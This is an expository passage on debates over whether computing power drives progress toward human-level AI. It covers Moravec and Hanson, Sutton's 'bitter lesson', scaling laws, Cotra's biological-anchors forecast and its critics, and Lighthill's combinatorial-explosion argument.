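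The economist Robin Hanson, in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (1998), asked whether progress was supposed to depend on the typical researcher's computer or on the fastest one that any researcher could get. If it depended on the typical computer, funders could speed up AI by firing nearly all the researchers and giving the rest supercomputers. If it depended on the fastest, Moravec had to show that nobody in AI had a fast computer before 1990, and Hanson thought some had used the Connection Machine, which had thousands of small processors. Moravec replied that he had tried a Connection Machine with 4,096 processors in 1992 and never got more than about 40 MIPS out of it, compared with 20 from his desktop computer, because the processors communicated too slowly.

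Hanson's other objection, which was harder to answer, was that success in fields limited by speed is poor evidence that faster hardware will help in fields limited by knowledge. Performance had followed hardware in chess, image analysis and speech, but many AI researchers had avoided those fields because speed seemed to be the obstacle there. They worked instead on problems where the obstacle seemed to be how much a program knows. Moravec answered that those researchers had made a "giant mistake" by copying only the conscious surface of thought. He said that most human intelligence was unconscious and required trillions of operations a second along with trillions of bytes of accumulated knowledge. Hanson asked whether faster hardware would do anything to supply that knowledge.

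Moravec then narrowed his claim. He admitted that if a few researchers were given a hundred trillion operations a second overnight, other bottlenecks would appear. He maintained only that computer power was "the pacing factor for AI" in the circumstances of the time. His answer has held up fairly well, because language models did acquire much of their knowledge through sheer computation. But they acquired it from text that people had written and put on the web, which faster processors would not have produced.

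Moravec illustrated what he meant by a pacing factor with a model in which a thousand researchers each cost $100,000 a year and each use a computer that also costs $100,000 a year. The computers start at 100 MIPS, human-level intelligence needs 100 million MIPS, and the price of computing halves every year. In this model, AI arrives in year 20. Firing half the researchers and doubling the computing power of the rest brings the date forward to year 19. Keeping only ten, each with a $10 million supercomputer, brings it forward to year 14, provided that those ten can make all the necessary discoveries. Moravec doubted that they could, because he thought discoveries depend partly on luck and a smaller group would have fewer chances to get lucky.

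Hanson pointed out that the model omitted how many trials the work would take, what each trial cost and how the number of trials depended on the number of researchers. If extra researchers were always equally productive, the best plan would be to stop all research now and hire millions of people on the day the hardware became cheap enough. This absurd conclusion follows if the date depends only on hardware. Once Moravec allowed that ten researchers might not be enough, his date depended on both the amount of trial and error and the price of computers. His evidence that the amount was manageable came from evolution, which he reckoned had produced human intelligence in no more than about 10^18 survival experiments.

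In 2000 he replied to people who think that computers have plenty of power but lack some mental principle, whether physical, situational or supernatural. He thought they had been misled by how easily computers do arithmetic. A clerk adding figures uses only a small part of the brain and has to suppress the rest, so a machine can beat the clerk with very little computation. Eyes and ears deliver megabytes of raw data every second, and the brain weighs vast numbers of hypotheses about what the data mean. He allowed that the idea that hardware is already sufficient could seem plausible for reasoning, but he called it "preposterous" for perception. This is a good argument that computers in 2000 were too weak to see as people do, but it doesn't rule out a missing principle, since a machine could lack both the power and the principle.

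He also described a trade-off between computing power and understanding. Simulating every neuron takes the most power and the least understanding. An abstract reasoning program might run on an existing computer, but finding it could take geniuses a lifetime or be beyond human ability. Moravec preferred a middle route, in which companies would build steadily better robots and keep whatever sold. Where insight failed, he expected trial and error to be enough. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, Bostrom (1998) also looked to bottom-up methods for the software when he argued that superhuman AI would arrive within the first third of this century.

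### The bitter lesson

The best-known modern argument for computation is Richard Sutton's *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argued that across seventy years of AI research, general methods that exploit more computation had beaten methods with built-in human knowledge by a large margin. In his account, researchers tend to work as if their computers will never get faster, so they build in what they know about a problem. This helps at first and is satisfying, but progress levels off, and somebody with a simpler method and a much bigger computer overtakes them.

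Sutton's examples include chess, where massive search beat programs that tried to capture human understanding of the game, and Go, where search combined with learning from self-play did the same about twenty years later. Statistical methods also beat programs built on knowledge of words and the human vocal tract in a 1970s speech recognition contest run by DARPA, the American defence research agency. Sutton identified search and learning as two general methods that seem to improve indefinitely with computation. He wrote that researchers should build in only those methods, because the contents of minds are endlessly complex and a machine has to discover them for itself.

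Sutton thinks programmers have to write only a procedure for finding what a person knows, rather than write all of it down, much as Turing hoped to write a child machine and then educate it. That makes it easier to believe that faster hardware would lead to the program, but somebody still has to invent the procedure. The problems in Sutton's history are also ones for which people did find a general method that worked, and nearly all of them have a clear measure of success, such as winning a game or naming the object in a picture.

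The computer vision researcher Samuel Albanie recalls spending months at Oxford on carefully designed network structures, until a simpler system that used far more computation "obliterated" his approach in early 2021. William Benzon reprints this account in *The compute theory of everything* (2026) and responds that computing power is "necessary, but not sufficient", because language models are a limited design.

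In *A Better Lesson*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks replied to Sutton that the winning systems had moved human ingenuity elsewhere rather than removed it. Image classifiers succeeded because people designed them to recognise an object wherever it appears in the frame. Making a network learn this from scratch would take many times more computation. The systems still lacked other useful knowledge. People see a stop sign as red in almost any light, whereas one driving system read a stop sign with some tape on it as a 45 mph limit. Brooks said that engineers who fix this by collecting and labelling more pictures are still building in knowledge.

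Brooks also objected that machine learning is inefficient. A child may need only a handful of examples where a network needs millions, and a self-driving car used about 2,500 watts for computing, compared with 20 for a brain. He added that Moore's law was slowing down. Companies have so far got round the slowdown by buying more chips, but that does not fix the inefficiency.

Sutton and Brooks disagree less than their titles suggest. Sutton accepts that modern vision networks rely on convolution, which Brooks credits to human engineers. Sutton regards it as a small, general idea that leaves the details to the machine, while Brooks regards it as proof that the machine needed help. Both descriptions are accurate. A forecaster who relies on the sufficiency premise has to know how many more such ideas human-level intelligence requires, and can't learn that from a list of past successes.

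### What scaling laws measure

In 2020 researchers began to put numbers on how much better a single method gets with more computation. Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI, in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found that the prediction error of language models falls smoothly as developers increase model size, data and training compute. A language model learns by predicting the next *token*, a word or piece of a word, and its error measures how surprised it is on average by the token that actually comes next. The researchers advised developers to spend most of any extra compute on larger models. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind corrected this in 2022, in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, and advised increasing model size and data in equal proportion. Their formula is

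*L* = 1.69 + 406.4 / *P*^0.34 + 410.7 / *D*^0.28,

where *L* is the error, *P* is the number of parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts, and *D* is the number of tokens in the training text. The constant 1.69 is the error that would remain however large the model and its training text became, because nobody can predict text perfectly.

Hoffmann's team tested their advice on Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens of training text. The formula gives

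*L* = 1.69 + 0.084 + 0.163 = 1.937.

Training takes about 6 × *P* × *D* operations, or 5.9 × 10^23 FLOP. With ten times the parameters and ten times the text, training would cost a hundred times as much, and the error would fall to 1.69 + 0.038 + 0.086 = 1.814. An error of 1.937 means that the model is as uncertain, on average, as someone choosing among 6.9 equally likely tokens. The hundredfold increase brings this down to 6.1, and no amount of scaling would take it below 5.4. (A later attempt to replicate the fit found problems with the published constants, so the decimals deserve little trust.)

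This is the most exact support anyone has found for the idea that computing power can replace insight. Within the range that the researchers tested, a developer could predict how much a bigger computer would improve the model without having any new ideas. But the developer could not use the formula to predict when the model will reach human level. The formula has no term for human ability, so it can't be used to work out whether a model whose uncertainty is equivalent to a choice among 6.1 tokens can do an accountant's job. The error is also an average over all the text. Most tokens in a mathematical proof are routine, and a model could predict them well and still miss the one step that matters. The error also depends on which text the researchers use and how they divide it into tokens, so there is no universal scale on which to mark a human-level score.

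Forecasters therefore also need to know how a model's prediction error relates to what it can do. They can estimate this relationship by testing existing models on exams and work tasks, but their forecast then depends on the relationship holding for models nobody has built.

### Computing while answering

Scaling laws for training also leave out the computation a model does after training. A language model performs roughly two FLOP per parameter for each token it writes, so a 70-billion-parameter model uses about 1.4 × 10^13 FLOP on an answer of 100 tokens. If it first writes 20,000 tokens of reasoning, it uses about 200 times as much. This extra computation, called test-time compute, resembles Deep Blue's search through chess moves, except that the model works through the problem in words.

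Letting an ordinary model write for longer doesn't help much. From 2024 companies used reinforcement learning to produce *reasoning models*, which are trained on problems whose answers a computer can check and learn which lines of working succeed. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate by Ho and Berg that the improvement is about what developers would get from ten times as much pretraining compute, the computation spent on learning to predict text. But each answer costs much more. The hardware to run long chains of working had existed for some time before anyone trained models to use them well, so the computing power did not automatically produce the program.

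OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, showed that total training compute can be a misleading guide to a model's capability. The research organisation Epoch AI estimates in *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) that GPT-5 took less training compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, although it did better on most tests. OpenAI had focused on *post-training*, the stage after a model has learned to predict text, and applied it to a smaller model. GPT-4.5 had disappointed OpenAI, according to the Epoch AI analyst Josh You. He told Transformer, in *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, that he believes the company thought GPT-4.5 was worse at coding than a smaller model from Anthropic.

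Some commentators took this to mean that scaling had stopped working. *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting* offers evidence against that, using the eight text-only Llama 3 models that Meta released in 2024, with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, to estimate how test scores rise with pretraining compute. GPT-4.5, with about ten times GPT-4's pretraining compute, did at least as well as the trend predicted. Pretraining still worked, but developers could get the same improvement far more cheaply by other methods. The industry analysts SemiAnalysis say in *RL Environments and RL for Science* that OpenAI built o1, o3 and GPT-5 on the same base model, GPT-4o, and that all the gains over eighteen months therefore came from post-training and more computation for reinforcement learning. OpenAI has not published the details that would confirm this.

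If SemiAnalysis is right, computing power was still producing progress, but only after researchers had found a better way to use it. That is a better fit for the view that computing power speeds up the search for programs than for the view that it is sufficient. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, appears to think that new ideas are becoming more important again. *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025) reports that he divides recent history into an age of research from 2012 to 2020, an age of scaling until 2025 and another age of research from 2026.

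Sutton himself doubts that language models are the right general method. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in September 2025, he objected that they learn to imitate what people write, whereas an intelligent agent learns from the consequences of its own actions. He granted that they use huge amounts of computation, but they also absorb huge amounts of human knowledge, and he expected systems that learn from experience to overtake them. If he is right, language models will be another example of a method that relies on human knowledge and is overtaken, rather than the bitter lesson's greatest success. Reinforcement learning on checkable problems partly answers his objection, since the model learns from what works. But the model still starts from human text, and it usually stops learning when the company releases it.

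### Whether better ideas need bigger machines

Gundlach and colleagues found signs that the value of ideas depends on how much computing power a developer has. Some of the best ideas may save little computation until that amount is large.

Gundlach and colleagues began with an estimate from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) that better methods had made language models about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. To see how much each known improvement had contributed, they trained small models and removed the improvements one at a time. Most of the improvements made the models less than twice as efficient. Together, all the improvements they tested, including the move to a new network design, made the small models only 7.9 times more efficient, while multiplying the separate gains would have given 21.7.

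They then compared two designs at different scales. The older one, the LSTM, reads text one token at a time. The transformer, which Google researchers introduced in 2017 and nearly all language models now use, compares all the tokens in a passage with one another. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much training compute as the transformer to reach a fairly poor level of prediction, and 29 times as much to reach a better one. If that trend continues up to the large training runs of 2023, at about 10^22 FLOP, switching to an early form of the transformer cuts the compute needed by a factor of 352. Hoffmann's rule for balancing model size and data, which also matters more at large scale, cuts it by a further factor of 3.7. With the smaller improvements, the total reduction is a factor of 3,360. For a developer with only 10^16 FLOP available, a decade of better methods may have reduced the compute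 needed by a factor of just 20, less than the factor of 32 that Moore's law provides in the same time.

The calculation extends results from models of at most 29 million parameters to models thousands of times larger, and a small error in the slope would change the total considerably. It also conflicts with the earlier study by Ho and colleagues, which allowed for methods that improve the rate at which error falls with scale and found their effect negligible. That study used published results from hundreds of models that differ in many ways at once, while Gundlach's team ran controlled comparisons on very small models, so neither settles how large the effect is in the largest models.

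Data may account for part of the remaining gap. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Patel and Han, 2026) compares changes in model design since GPT-2 with changes in training text since 2019, and finds that the text made more difference in a small-scale test. Patel and Han warn against concluding that the work on models hardly mattered. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* likewise suggests that better data may explain most of the apparent progress in software. Brooks could fairly claim this as support, because people decided which text was worth keeping. Sutton could reply that developers increasingly train a classifier to choose it.

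If the best ideas work well only at large scale, researchers with small computers may never notice them. A method that looks mediocre in a small test could be the best one available in a run a million times larger. That strengthens the case that power speeds up the search, and AI companies spend their money accordingly. Epoch AI, in *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*, concludes from media reports that most of OpenAI's computing in 2024 went on experiments, rather than on training its released models or answering users. In 1976, Moravec wanted faster machines for much the same purpose.

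*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts the finding about scale and uses a simple model to show what it could mean. Let *A* be the quality of the available algorithms and *T* the training compute. Economists usually assume that a system's capability is *A* × *T*, so making the algorithms ten times better always makes the system ten times more capable. In an extreme case of dependence on scale, capability is instead the smaller of *A* and *T*, multiplied by *T*. With *A* = 10 and *T* = 100, capability is 1,000. Improving the algorithms to *A* = 100 raises it to 10,000, but improving them further to *A* = 1,000 has no effect without more compute. In this case, better programming could not make up for a lack of computing power, contrary to what McCarthy believed.

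The same paper offers another explanation, which is more favorable to McCarthy. Researchers may have found methods that suit powerful computers because they expected computing power to keep growing and looked for such methods. If computing power had stayed scarce, they might have put the same effort into programs that use it more efficiently.

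## Dating human-level AI by the computation needed to train it

Training a program takes far more computation than running it, so a newer version of the power argument dates human-level AI by the computation needed for training. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) traces the method back to Moravec, Kurzweil and the AI researcher Shane Legg, who all started from the number of operations the brain performs each second. In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy, switched the calculation to training. She estimated how many FLOP a developer would need with the methods of 2020, and then when somebody could afford them.

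Cotra defined transformative AI (TAI) as AI that would speed up economic growth about tenfold, from roughly 3% a year to 30%. She thought a single model could do this only if it learned new skills about as efficiently as a person, so her target is close to human-level machine intelligence plus a large economic effect.

### Six anchors

Nobody can measure the computation needed to train a system that doesn't exist. Cotra looked for quantities in biology that might resemble it, and called them anchors. Three of her six anchors assume a neural network of roughly the brain's size, and for these she used the formula

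training FLOP = *F* × *H* × *N*.

*F* is the computation the model needs to do as much thinking as a person does in one second (a "subjective second"), however fast the machine runs. She set it at 10^16 FLOP, ten times her central figure for the brain, because she expected human designs to be somewhat less efficient than evolution's. *N*, the number of examples the model must learn from, is roughly 1,700 × *P*^0.8, where *P* is the number of parameters. Based on existing networks, she expected a model doing this much computation to have about 3 × 10^14 parameters, which makes *N* about 6.5 × 10^14.

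*H*, the effective horizon, is how long the model has to think and act before its training can show whether one way of behaving is better than another. A program that predicts the next word finds out almost at once. A program that runs a company might not find out for years. With a horizon of one year, or 3.2 × 10^7 seconds, the formula gives

10^16 × 3.2 × 10^7 × 6.5 × 10^14 ≈ 2 × 10^38 FLOP.

Cotra's median for this case is 10^38. She combined whole probability distributions, so her medians don't exactly match the products of single values. For the shortest horizons, the product is about twenty times higher than her median.

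The horizon was Cotra's biggest source of uncertainty. She feared that it might be long because standard training methods learn very inefficiently (GPT-3 took in about 3,000 years' worth of reading), so a model that learns as well as a person may need a better way of learning. Evolution produced one in humans, but it got feedback only once a generation. The horizon could also be short, because people can reward behaviour that they expect to have good results later, long chains of reasoning consist of short steps, and skills learned on short tasks may carry over to long ones. OpenAI's program for the video game Dota 2 learned with a horizon of about two minutes, although a game takes about twenty. The program's fast tactics made up for its mediocre strategy. Using a simple model of how training might divide its examples between short and long tasks, Cotra got an effective horizon of either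 15 minutes or 4.4 years, depending on one fraction that she could only guess.

| Anchor | What sets the amount of computation | Median FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human lifetime | A brain's computation up to age 32, times 1,000 | 10^27 | 5% |
| Short horizon | A brain-sized network, feedback after about 32 seconds | 10^31 | 20% |
| Genome | As many parameters as the genome has bytes, feedback after years | 3 × 10^33 | 10% |
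| Medium horizon | A brain-sized network, feedback after about 9 hours | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Long horizon | A brain-sized network, feedback after about a year | 10^38 | 15% |
| Evolution | All the computation in animal brains since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |

She gave the remaining 10% to the possibility that even the evolution anchor is too low, and assumed that in that case nobody would build transformative AI this century.

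The lifetime anchor starts from 10^15 FLOP/s for a billion seconds, or 10^24 FLOP. Cotra raised this a thousandfold, partly because trained models already needed far more experience than a person gets in a lifetime. She still gave the anchor little weight. AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the game StarCraft, had used 10^23 FLOP for around $1 million, and she thought some company would already have paid for a few more powers of ten if that were enough to transform the economy. She ruled out values below 10^23 FLOP and discounted those up to 10^27, which raised the anchor's median to about 10^28.

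The genome anchor is based on the observation that evolution searched among compact genomes, each about 750 megabytes, rather than among all possible brains. Cotra doubted that researchers could do the same. If they could, training a small model to learn new video games as fast as a person would have cost less than $3 million, and nobody had done it. She estimated that training an ordinary network to do this would have cost about $200 million, which would explain why nobody had.

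She estimated the computation done over evolution by multiplying 10^16 seconds, the time since the first neurons, by 10^25 FLOP/s. She got the second number by assuming that 10^21 ancestors were alive at any time and that the average one resembled a nematode, a tiny worm, and performed 10,000 FLOP/s. By this estimate, all of AlphaStar's training used less computation than the world's animals performed in one second. She thought engineers could probably do better than evolution, because its populations were much larger than necessary and it selected on very noisy results.

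### From FLOP to years

A fixed amount of training becomes more feasible as chips get cheaper, companies spend more, and better algorithms reduce the computation required. Multiplying the effects of these three trends gives the growth in effective compute. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* (Hadshar 2023) lists the values Cotra used from 2025 onwards. The price of computing halves every 2.5 years, and better algorithms halve the computation required every 2 to 3.5 years, depending on the anchor. Spending on the largest training run starts at $1 billion and doubles every two years at first, then grows more slowly, up to a limit of 1% of GDP. Together these rates multiply effective compute by about 2.1 to 2.6 a year.

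As with Moore's law, the wait depends on the logarithm of the gap and on the rate of growth. A gap of ten orders of magnitude closes in about 18 years if effective compute grows 3.6 times a year, and in under 10 years if it grows 10.7 times. An anchor that is a thousand times too high makes the estimated date only five and a half years too late at the slower rate, and three years too late at the faster one. The growth rate affects the date at least as much as the anchor does, though much of the argument over biological anchors has been about the anchors.

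Cotra's median estimate for transformative AI was about 2050, and in 2022 she moved it to 2040. *Red-teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines* gives her probability of transformative AI by 2036 as 18% on her best guess, 2% on conservative inputs and 45% on aggressive ones. By 2100, the three forecasts ranged from 60% to 90%.

The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist argued that, despite its detail, Cotra's model rested mostly on the assumption that Moore's law would continue. If computing keeps getting cheaper for long enough, somebody can eventually afford any amount, even enough to rerun evolution. He added that much of the rest depended on the forecast for algorithms. Cotra had acknowledged, "I have done very little research into algorithmic progress trends."

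Hadshar's comparison supports the complaint that a few inputs decide the result. She took forecasts from a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, where *superforecasters*, people with a strong record of predicting world events, answered similar questions about prices, spending and algorithms. Putting their answers into the model, with the anchors unchanged, moved the median from 2050 to about 2090. The biggest cause was their forecast that spending would double every 8.4 years. They also badly underestimated the level of spending. They expected the most expensive training run by the end of 2024 to cost $35 million, but Epoch AI estimates that one had already cost more than that by 2023.

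### Yudkowsky's objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of AI since the early 2000s, rejected the whole approach in a 2021 essay. He argued that brains and AI programs use computation so differently that you can't estimate how much one needs from how much the other uses. A brain also uses about 20 watts of power, but nobody would predict that AI will arrive once engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts.

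He also expected someone to discover a new way of building AI that a smooth rate of algorithmic progress could not represent, just as no amount of money would have bought an airliner in 1900. If existing methods were going to take until the 2050s, people would probably find a better one first. He therefore thought Cotra's estimate was too late, though he refused to offer his own.

Yudkowsky cited Moravec as a warning, saying that he had calculated in 1988 that computers would match the brain by 2010, had predicted human-level AI for that year, and had been wrong for the same reason that Cotra would be. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* interprets the 1988 forecast the same way, and adds that in 1999 Moravec revised the date to 2040. Others consider this unfair, because the dates in Moravec's 1988 book *Mind Children* were for hardware. He expected a $10 million supercomputer to have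 enough power before 2010 and a $1,000 personal computer to have it by 2030. The 2010 date was fine as a claim about hardware. But Moravec did believe that programs would follow the hardware fairly quickly, so Yudkowsky was attacking a view that Moravec held, even if the date was not quite Moravec's.

*Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* argues that most of the critique targets assumptions Cotra explicitly did not make about how developers will build transformative AI and how far her estimates of computation determine the date. Cold Takes' *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* accepts most of the specific criticisms but still finds the method useful for the more modest purpose of ruling out dates that are much too early or too late.

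The comparison with watts is somewhat unfair, because computation is much closer than electricity to what a mind does. Cotra also had some evidence, though imprecise, that figures from nature are relevant to artificial systems. Paul Christiano had compared human inventions with their natural counterparts and found that the inventions typically used 10 to 1,000 times as much energy and took 1,000 to 100,000 times as much to make. If computation tracks ability at all, the models of 2020 should have been less capable than mice and somewhat more capable than bees. Cotra thought this was not obviously wrong, but it would be hard to show that it was right, because there is no scale for comparing a language model with a bee.

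### Davidson's model and Crox's check

In 2023 Tom Davidson, also of Open Philanthropy, extended the model to include AI's effect on its own development. *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* keeps the core of Cotra's model but uses a different threshold, AI that can readily do every cognitive task as well as a human professional. Two feedback loops speed progress toward it. As Astral Codex Ten explains, impressive demonstrations cause investors to "wake up" and pay for much bigger training runs, and AI systems increasingly take over AI research. Davidson guessed that effective compute would have to grow a hundredfold to take AI from doing 1% of tasks to 20%, and another ten-thousandfold to take it from 20% to 100%.

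*What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a retrospective that Scott Alexander published on his blog Astral Codex Ten in February 2026, reports that Davidson's additions moved the median from 2053 to 2043. It also describes a 2025 check by John Crox, who replaced the earlier growth rates with Epoch AI's measurements and got a date of 2030. In those measurements, effective compute grew 10.7 times a year. Physical computation for the largest training runs grew 3.6 times a year, and better algorithms contributed another factor of 3.0.

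The long-run settings in Cotra's and Davidson's models imply slower growth than the 3.6 times a year that Alexander says both expected. Crox put the rate in Davidson's original model at about 2.5 times a year, and Cotra's inputs from 2025 onwards multiply to between 2.1 and 2.6. The models were therefore further from the measured rate than Alexander's retrospective suggests.

Crox also lowered the amount of computation needed to train AI capable of full automation from 10^36 FLOP to 2 × 10^32, assuming 2022 algorithms, a change the retrospective leaves out. In the version of Davidson's model that he started from, AI could automate the whole economy in 2040. Epoch AI's growth rates alone brought this date forward to late 2034, the lower training requirement alone brought it forward to 2032, and both together brought it forward to late 2028. His headline date of 2030 is the average of a central,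 an aggressive and a conservative scenario.

Crox based the lower requirement on what AI systems could already do. He judged that the best systems of late 2024 could do about 2.5% of the tasks in AI research, estimated that training them had taken about 10^27 FLOP of effective compute, and used Davidson's curve to work out how much more it would take to reach 100%. He acknowledged that the 2.5% was hard to ground in data. Much of the move to 2030 came from using existing AI systems, instead of the brain, as the starting point.

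### Whether one bad input explains the error

Alexander concludes that Cotra got the structure of her forecast right. Progress since 2020 has come largely from more computation, effective compute has proved a workable measure, and no breakthrough has made the calculation irrelevant. But she underestimated the rate of algorithmic progress, putting it at roughly 30% a year when it was really 200%. He thinks correcting that one number would have brought her forecast very close to current ones.

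A rough calculation mostly supports him. Training GPT-3 took about 10^23 FLOP in 2020, so the medium-horizon anchor, at 3 × 10^34 FLOP, was eleven and a half orders of magnitude higher.

| Yearly growth in effective compute | Year the medium-horizon anchor comes within reach |
|---|---|
| 2.5, near the models' long-run settings | 2049 |
| 5.8, with only algorithmic progress corrected | 2035 |
| 10.7, with everything corrected | 2031 |

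This is cruder than Cotra's model, because she expected spending to jump before 2025 and then rise more slowly. But it shows that one wrong growth rate can account for most of a twenty-year error, if the medium-horizon anchor is about right.

Alexander doesn't think the choice of anchor matters much. The highest and lowest roughly cancel out, and a forecast that uses only the medium-horizon anchor gives nearly the same date as the full mixture. (He gives the evolution anchor as 10^45 FLOP, ten thousand times Cotra's figure.) He also argues that the short-horizon anchor has already failed, because AI systems can do tasks that take people hours, as the evaluation organisation METR finds, but are still not transformative. He seems to conflate two measures here. METR measures the length of the tasks a system can finish, whereas Cotra's horizon is how long a system must work in training before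 it gets useful feedback. If systems that learned mostly from quick feedback can do work that takes hours, that is some evidence for the short-horizon anchor, which relies on skills carrying over from short tasks to long ones.

Critics of this verdict, taking Yudkowsky's side, reply that the anchors never had any connection with reality, so averaging them could not help. They compare the method to a Fermi estimate, in which you guess several quantities and multiply them. If you make five guesses, each wrong by a factor of two in a random direction, the answer will typically be wrong by less than a factor of five. But if one of the guesses has nothing to do with the question, the answer can be wrong by any amount. They see the nematodes as a sign that this had happened. The computation inside a worm has no obvious bearing on how humans came to be intelligent, and they think the use of such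 a number should have cast doubt on the others produced by the same process.

This is a good objection to treating the weighted average as a measurement. It has less force against the medium-horizon anchor alone, which doesn't involve worms. But that anchor still depends on guesses about the brain and the horizon, and on an extrapolation from networks thousands of times smaller. Its plausible date may have been luck, as Alexander concedes.

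The critics also dispute Alexander's claim that no breakthrough occurred, saying that test-time compute was the kind of shift Yudkowsky meant. Each new generation of OpenAI's models had used about a hundred times the training compute of the one before, but GPT-5 probably used less than ten times as much as GPT-4 and improved by other means. Alexander agrees that something changed in 2024, but considers it too small to show up on a scale of twelve orders of magnitude. Ho and Berg's estimate supports his view. They found that reasoning training was worth about as much as a tenfold increase in pretraining, and at recent rates effective compute grows that much in a year. A jump of that size brings the date forward without making the model useless. Whether it counts as the new paradigm Yudkowsky had in mind depends partly on how the term is defined, because he never said how large the shift would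 have to be.

Alexander thinks Yudkowsky's conclusion was right in any case. Yudkowsky had argued that AI would arrive sooner than Cotra expected, either because existing methods would succeed early or because someone would find new ones, and Alexander says existing methods are succeeding early. But all of these verdicts compare one forecast with another. Nobody has yet built AI that raises economic growth to 30% a year, and some readers still think a date around 2045 or 2050 is reasonable for a change that extreme.

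The model's treatment of uncertainty is easier to criticise. It gave only about an 8% chance that enough computation for transformative AI would be available by 2030, though 2030 is now a fairly ordinary forecast. Marius Hobbhahn, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, traced the overconfidence to the growth rates. Cotra gave the training requirement a range of many orders of magnitude but used single values for the rates of change in prices and algorithms, the inputs with the greatest effect on the date.

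### How fast algorithms improve

Cotra took her rate mainly from a study by Hernandez and Brown, who retrained six image classifiers dating from 2012 to 2019. The 2019 model needed 44 times less computation to match the 2012 one, so the requirement had halved about every 16 months. She then lowered the rate, because image classification has a clear score that thousands of researchers can work directly on improving, and nobody can do that for transformative AI. According to Astral Codex Ten, she should have raised it, because researchers had already found the easy improvements for an old, simple test, while there was still plenty to find at the frontier.

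Estimates of the yearly gain still differ widely. The figures below for Gundlach and colleagues and for Ho and colleagues are their totals for 2012 to 2023, spread evenly over the years.

| Estimate | What it covers | Efficiency gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra | Transformative AI, from 2025 | 1.2 to 1.4 times |
| Gundlach and colleagues, small developers | Language models | about 1.3 times |
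| Superforecasters, in Hadshar | Image classifiers, 2024 to 2030 | 1.5 times |
| Hernandez and Brown | Image classifiers, 2012 to 2019 | 1.7 times |
| Gundlach and colleagues, largest developers | Language models | a little over 2 times |
| Ho and colleagues | Language models | about 2.5 times |
| Epoch AI | Recent models, including better data | 3 times |

If physical computation keeps growing 3.6 times a year, an algorithmic gain of 3 times a year brings the medium-horizon anchor within reach in 2031, and a gain of 1.3 times brings it within reach in 2037. These estimates of algorithmic gain are far apart, but the dates differ by only six years because physical computation is growing so fast. If that growth slowed, reaching the anchor would depend more on algorithmic gains, and the gap between the dates would widen.

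The two rates may also depend on each other. Multiplying them assumes that researchers would keep finding better algorithms at the same rate even if their computing power stopped growing. Gundlach and colleagues found that the most valuable improvements save a lot of computation only in very large training runs. If that is right, a developer who can no longer afford bigger runs will also gain less from new ideas, and growth in effective compute will slow by more than the spending figures suggest. Crox partly allowed for this. He expected spending to slow before 2030, when the data centres for a single company's next generation of models would cost hundreds of billions of dollars, and he assumed that algorithmic progress would slow half as much.

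## Arguments that the required computation is out of reach

Cotra, Davidson and Crox disagreed about when somebody could afford the computation for human-level AI, but all three thought it would probably happen within decades. Some sceptics think nobody will ever be able to afford it. To show this, they have to rule out every route to human-level intelligence, and the main dispute is whether they have ruled out more than one.

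### Combinatorial explosion

A chess player has about 35 legal moves in a typical position. If a program examines every sequence of *d* moves, counting each player's moves separately, it has to look at about 35^*d* positions. That is 1.5 million positions for four moves, 2.3 × 10^12 for eight and 2.8 × 10^15 for ten. A computer a thousand times faster can look only

log 1,000 / log 35 ≈ 1.9

moves further ahead. If computers double in speed every two years, the programmer has to wait twenty years to see one more move by each side. The same thing happens wherever a program has to choose among many options at each of many steps, as in proving a theorem or interpreting a sentence. This growth is known as the combinatorial explosion.

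James Lighthill, an applied mathematician at Cambridge, blamed the failures of AI mainly on the combinatorial explosion. The Science Research Council, which funded British university research, had asked him for an outsider's view of the field, and he spent two months reading and talking to researchers. Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues' *Lighthill Report* (1973), published by the Council, contains his survey and comments by other scientists. In theorem proving, he wrote, the explosion was "rapidly cancelling out any advantages from increase in computer power". Speech recognisers could learn from new speakers only if the vocabulary was tiny, such as the ten digits. Terry Winograd's celebrated program could discuss coloured blocks on a table top, but even this took a large computer and the conversation was slow. Lighthill expected the explosion to defeat any attempt to extend the program's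 methods to a much wider world.

He acknowledged that some programs avoided the explosion, but only because people had built in detailed knowledge of the problem. Chess programs looked a few moves ahead and scored the resulting positions with a formula devised by people. He concluded that "The intelligence contribution is human". On this view, the explosion would defeat any general program, and a specialised program would owe its intelligence to its designers. He agreed, correctly, with those who expected nobody to build a highly general learning system in the twentieth century. British AI research then lost much of its standing for almost a decade.

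Three years before his argument with Moravec about raw computing power, John McCarthy responded to Lighthill's objection about the combinatorial explosion. In his *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"*, McCarthy wrote that AI researchers had known about the explosion from the beginning, and that "heuristic" normally meant a device for reducing it. Experiments had also shown that chess programs depended less on their scoring formula than Lighthill thought. When a program made a mistake, it had usually failed to examine the right line of play.

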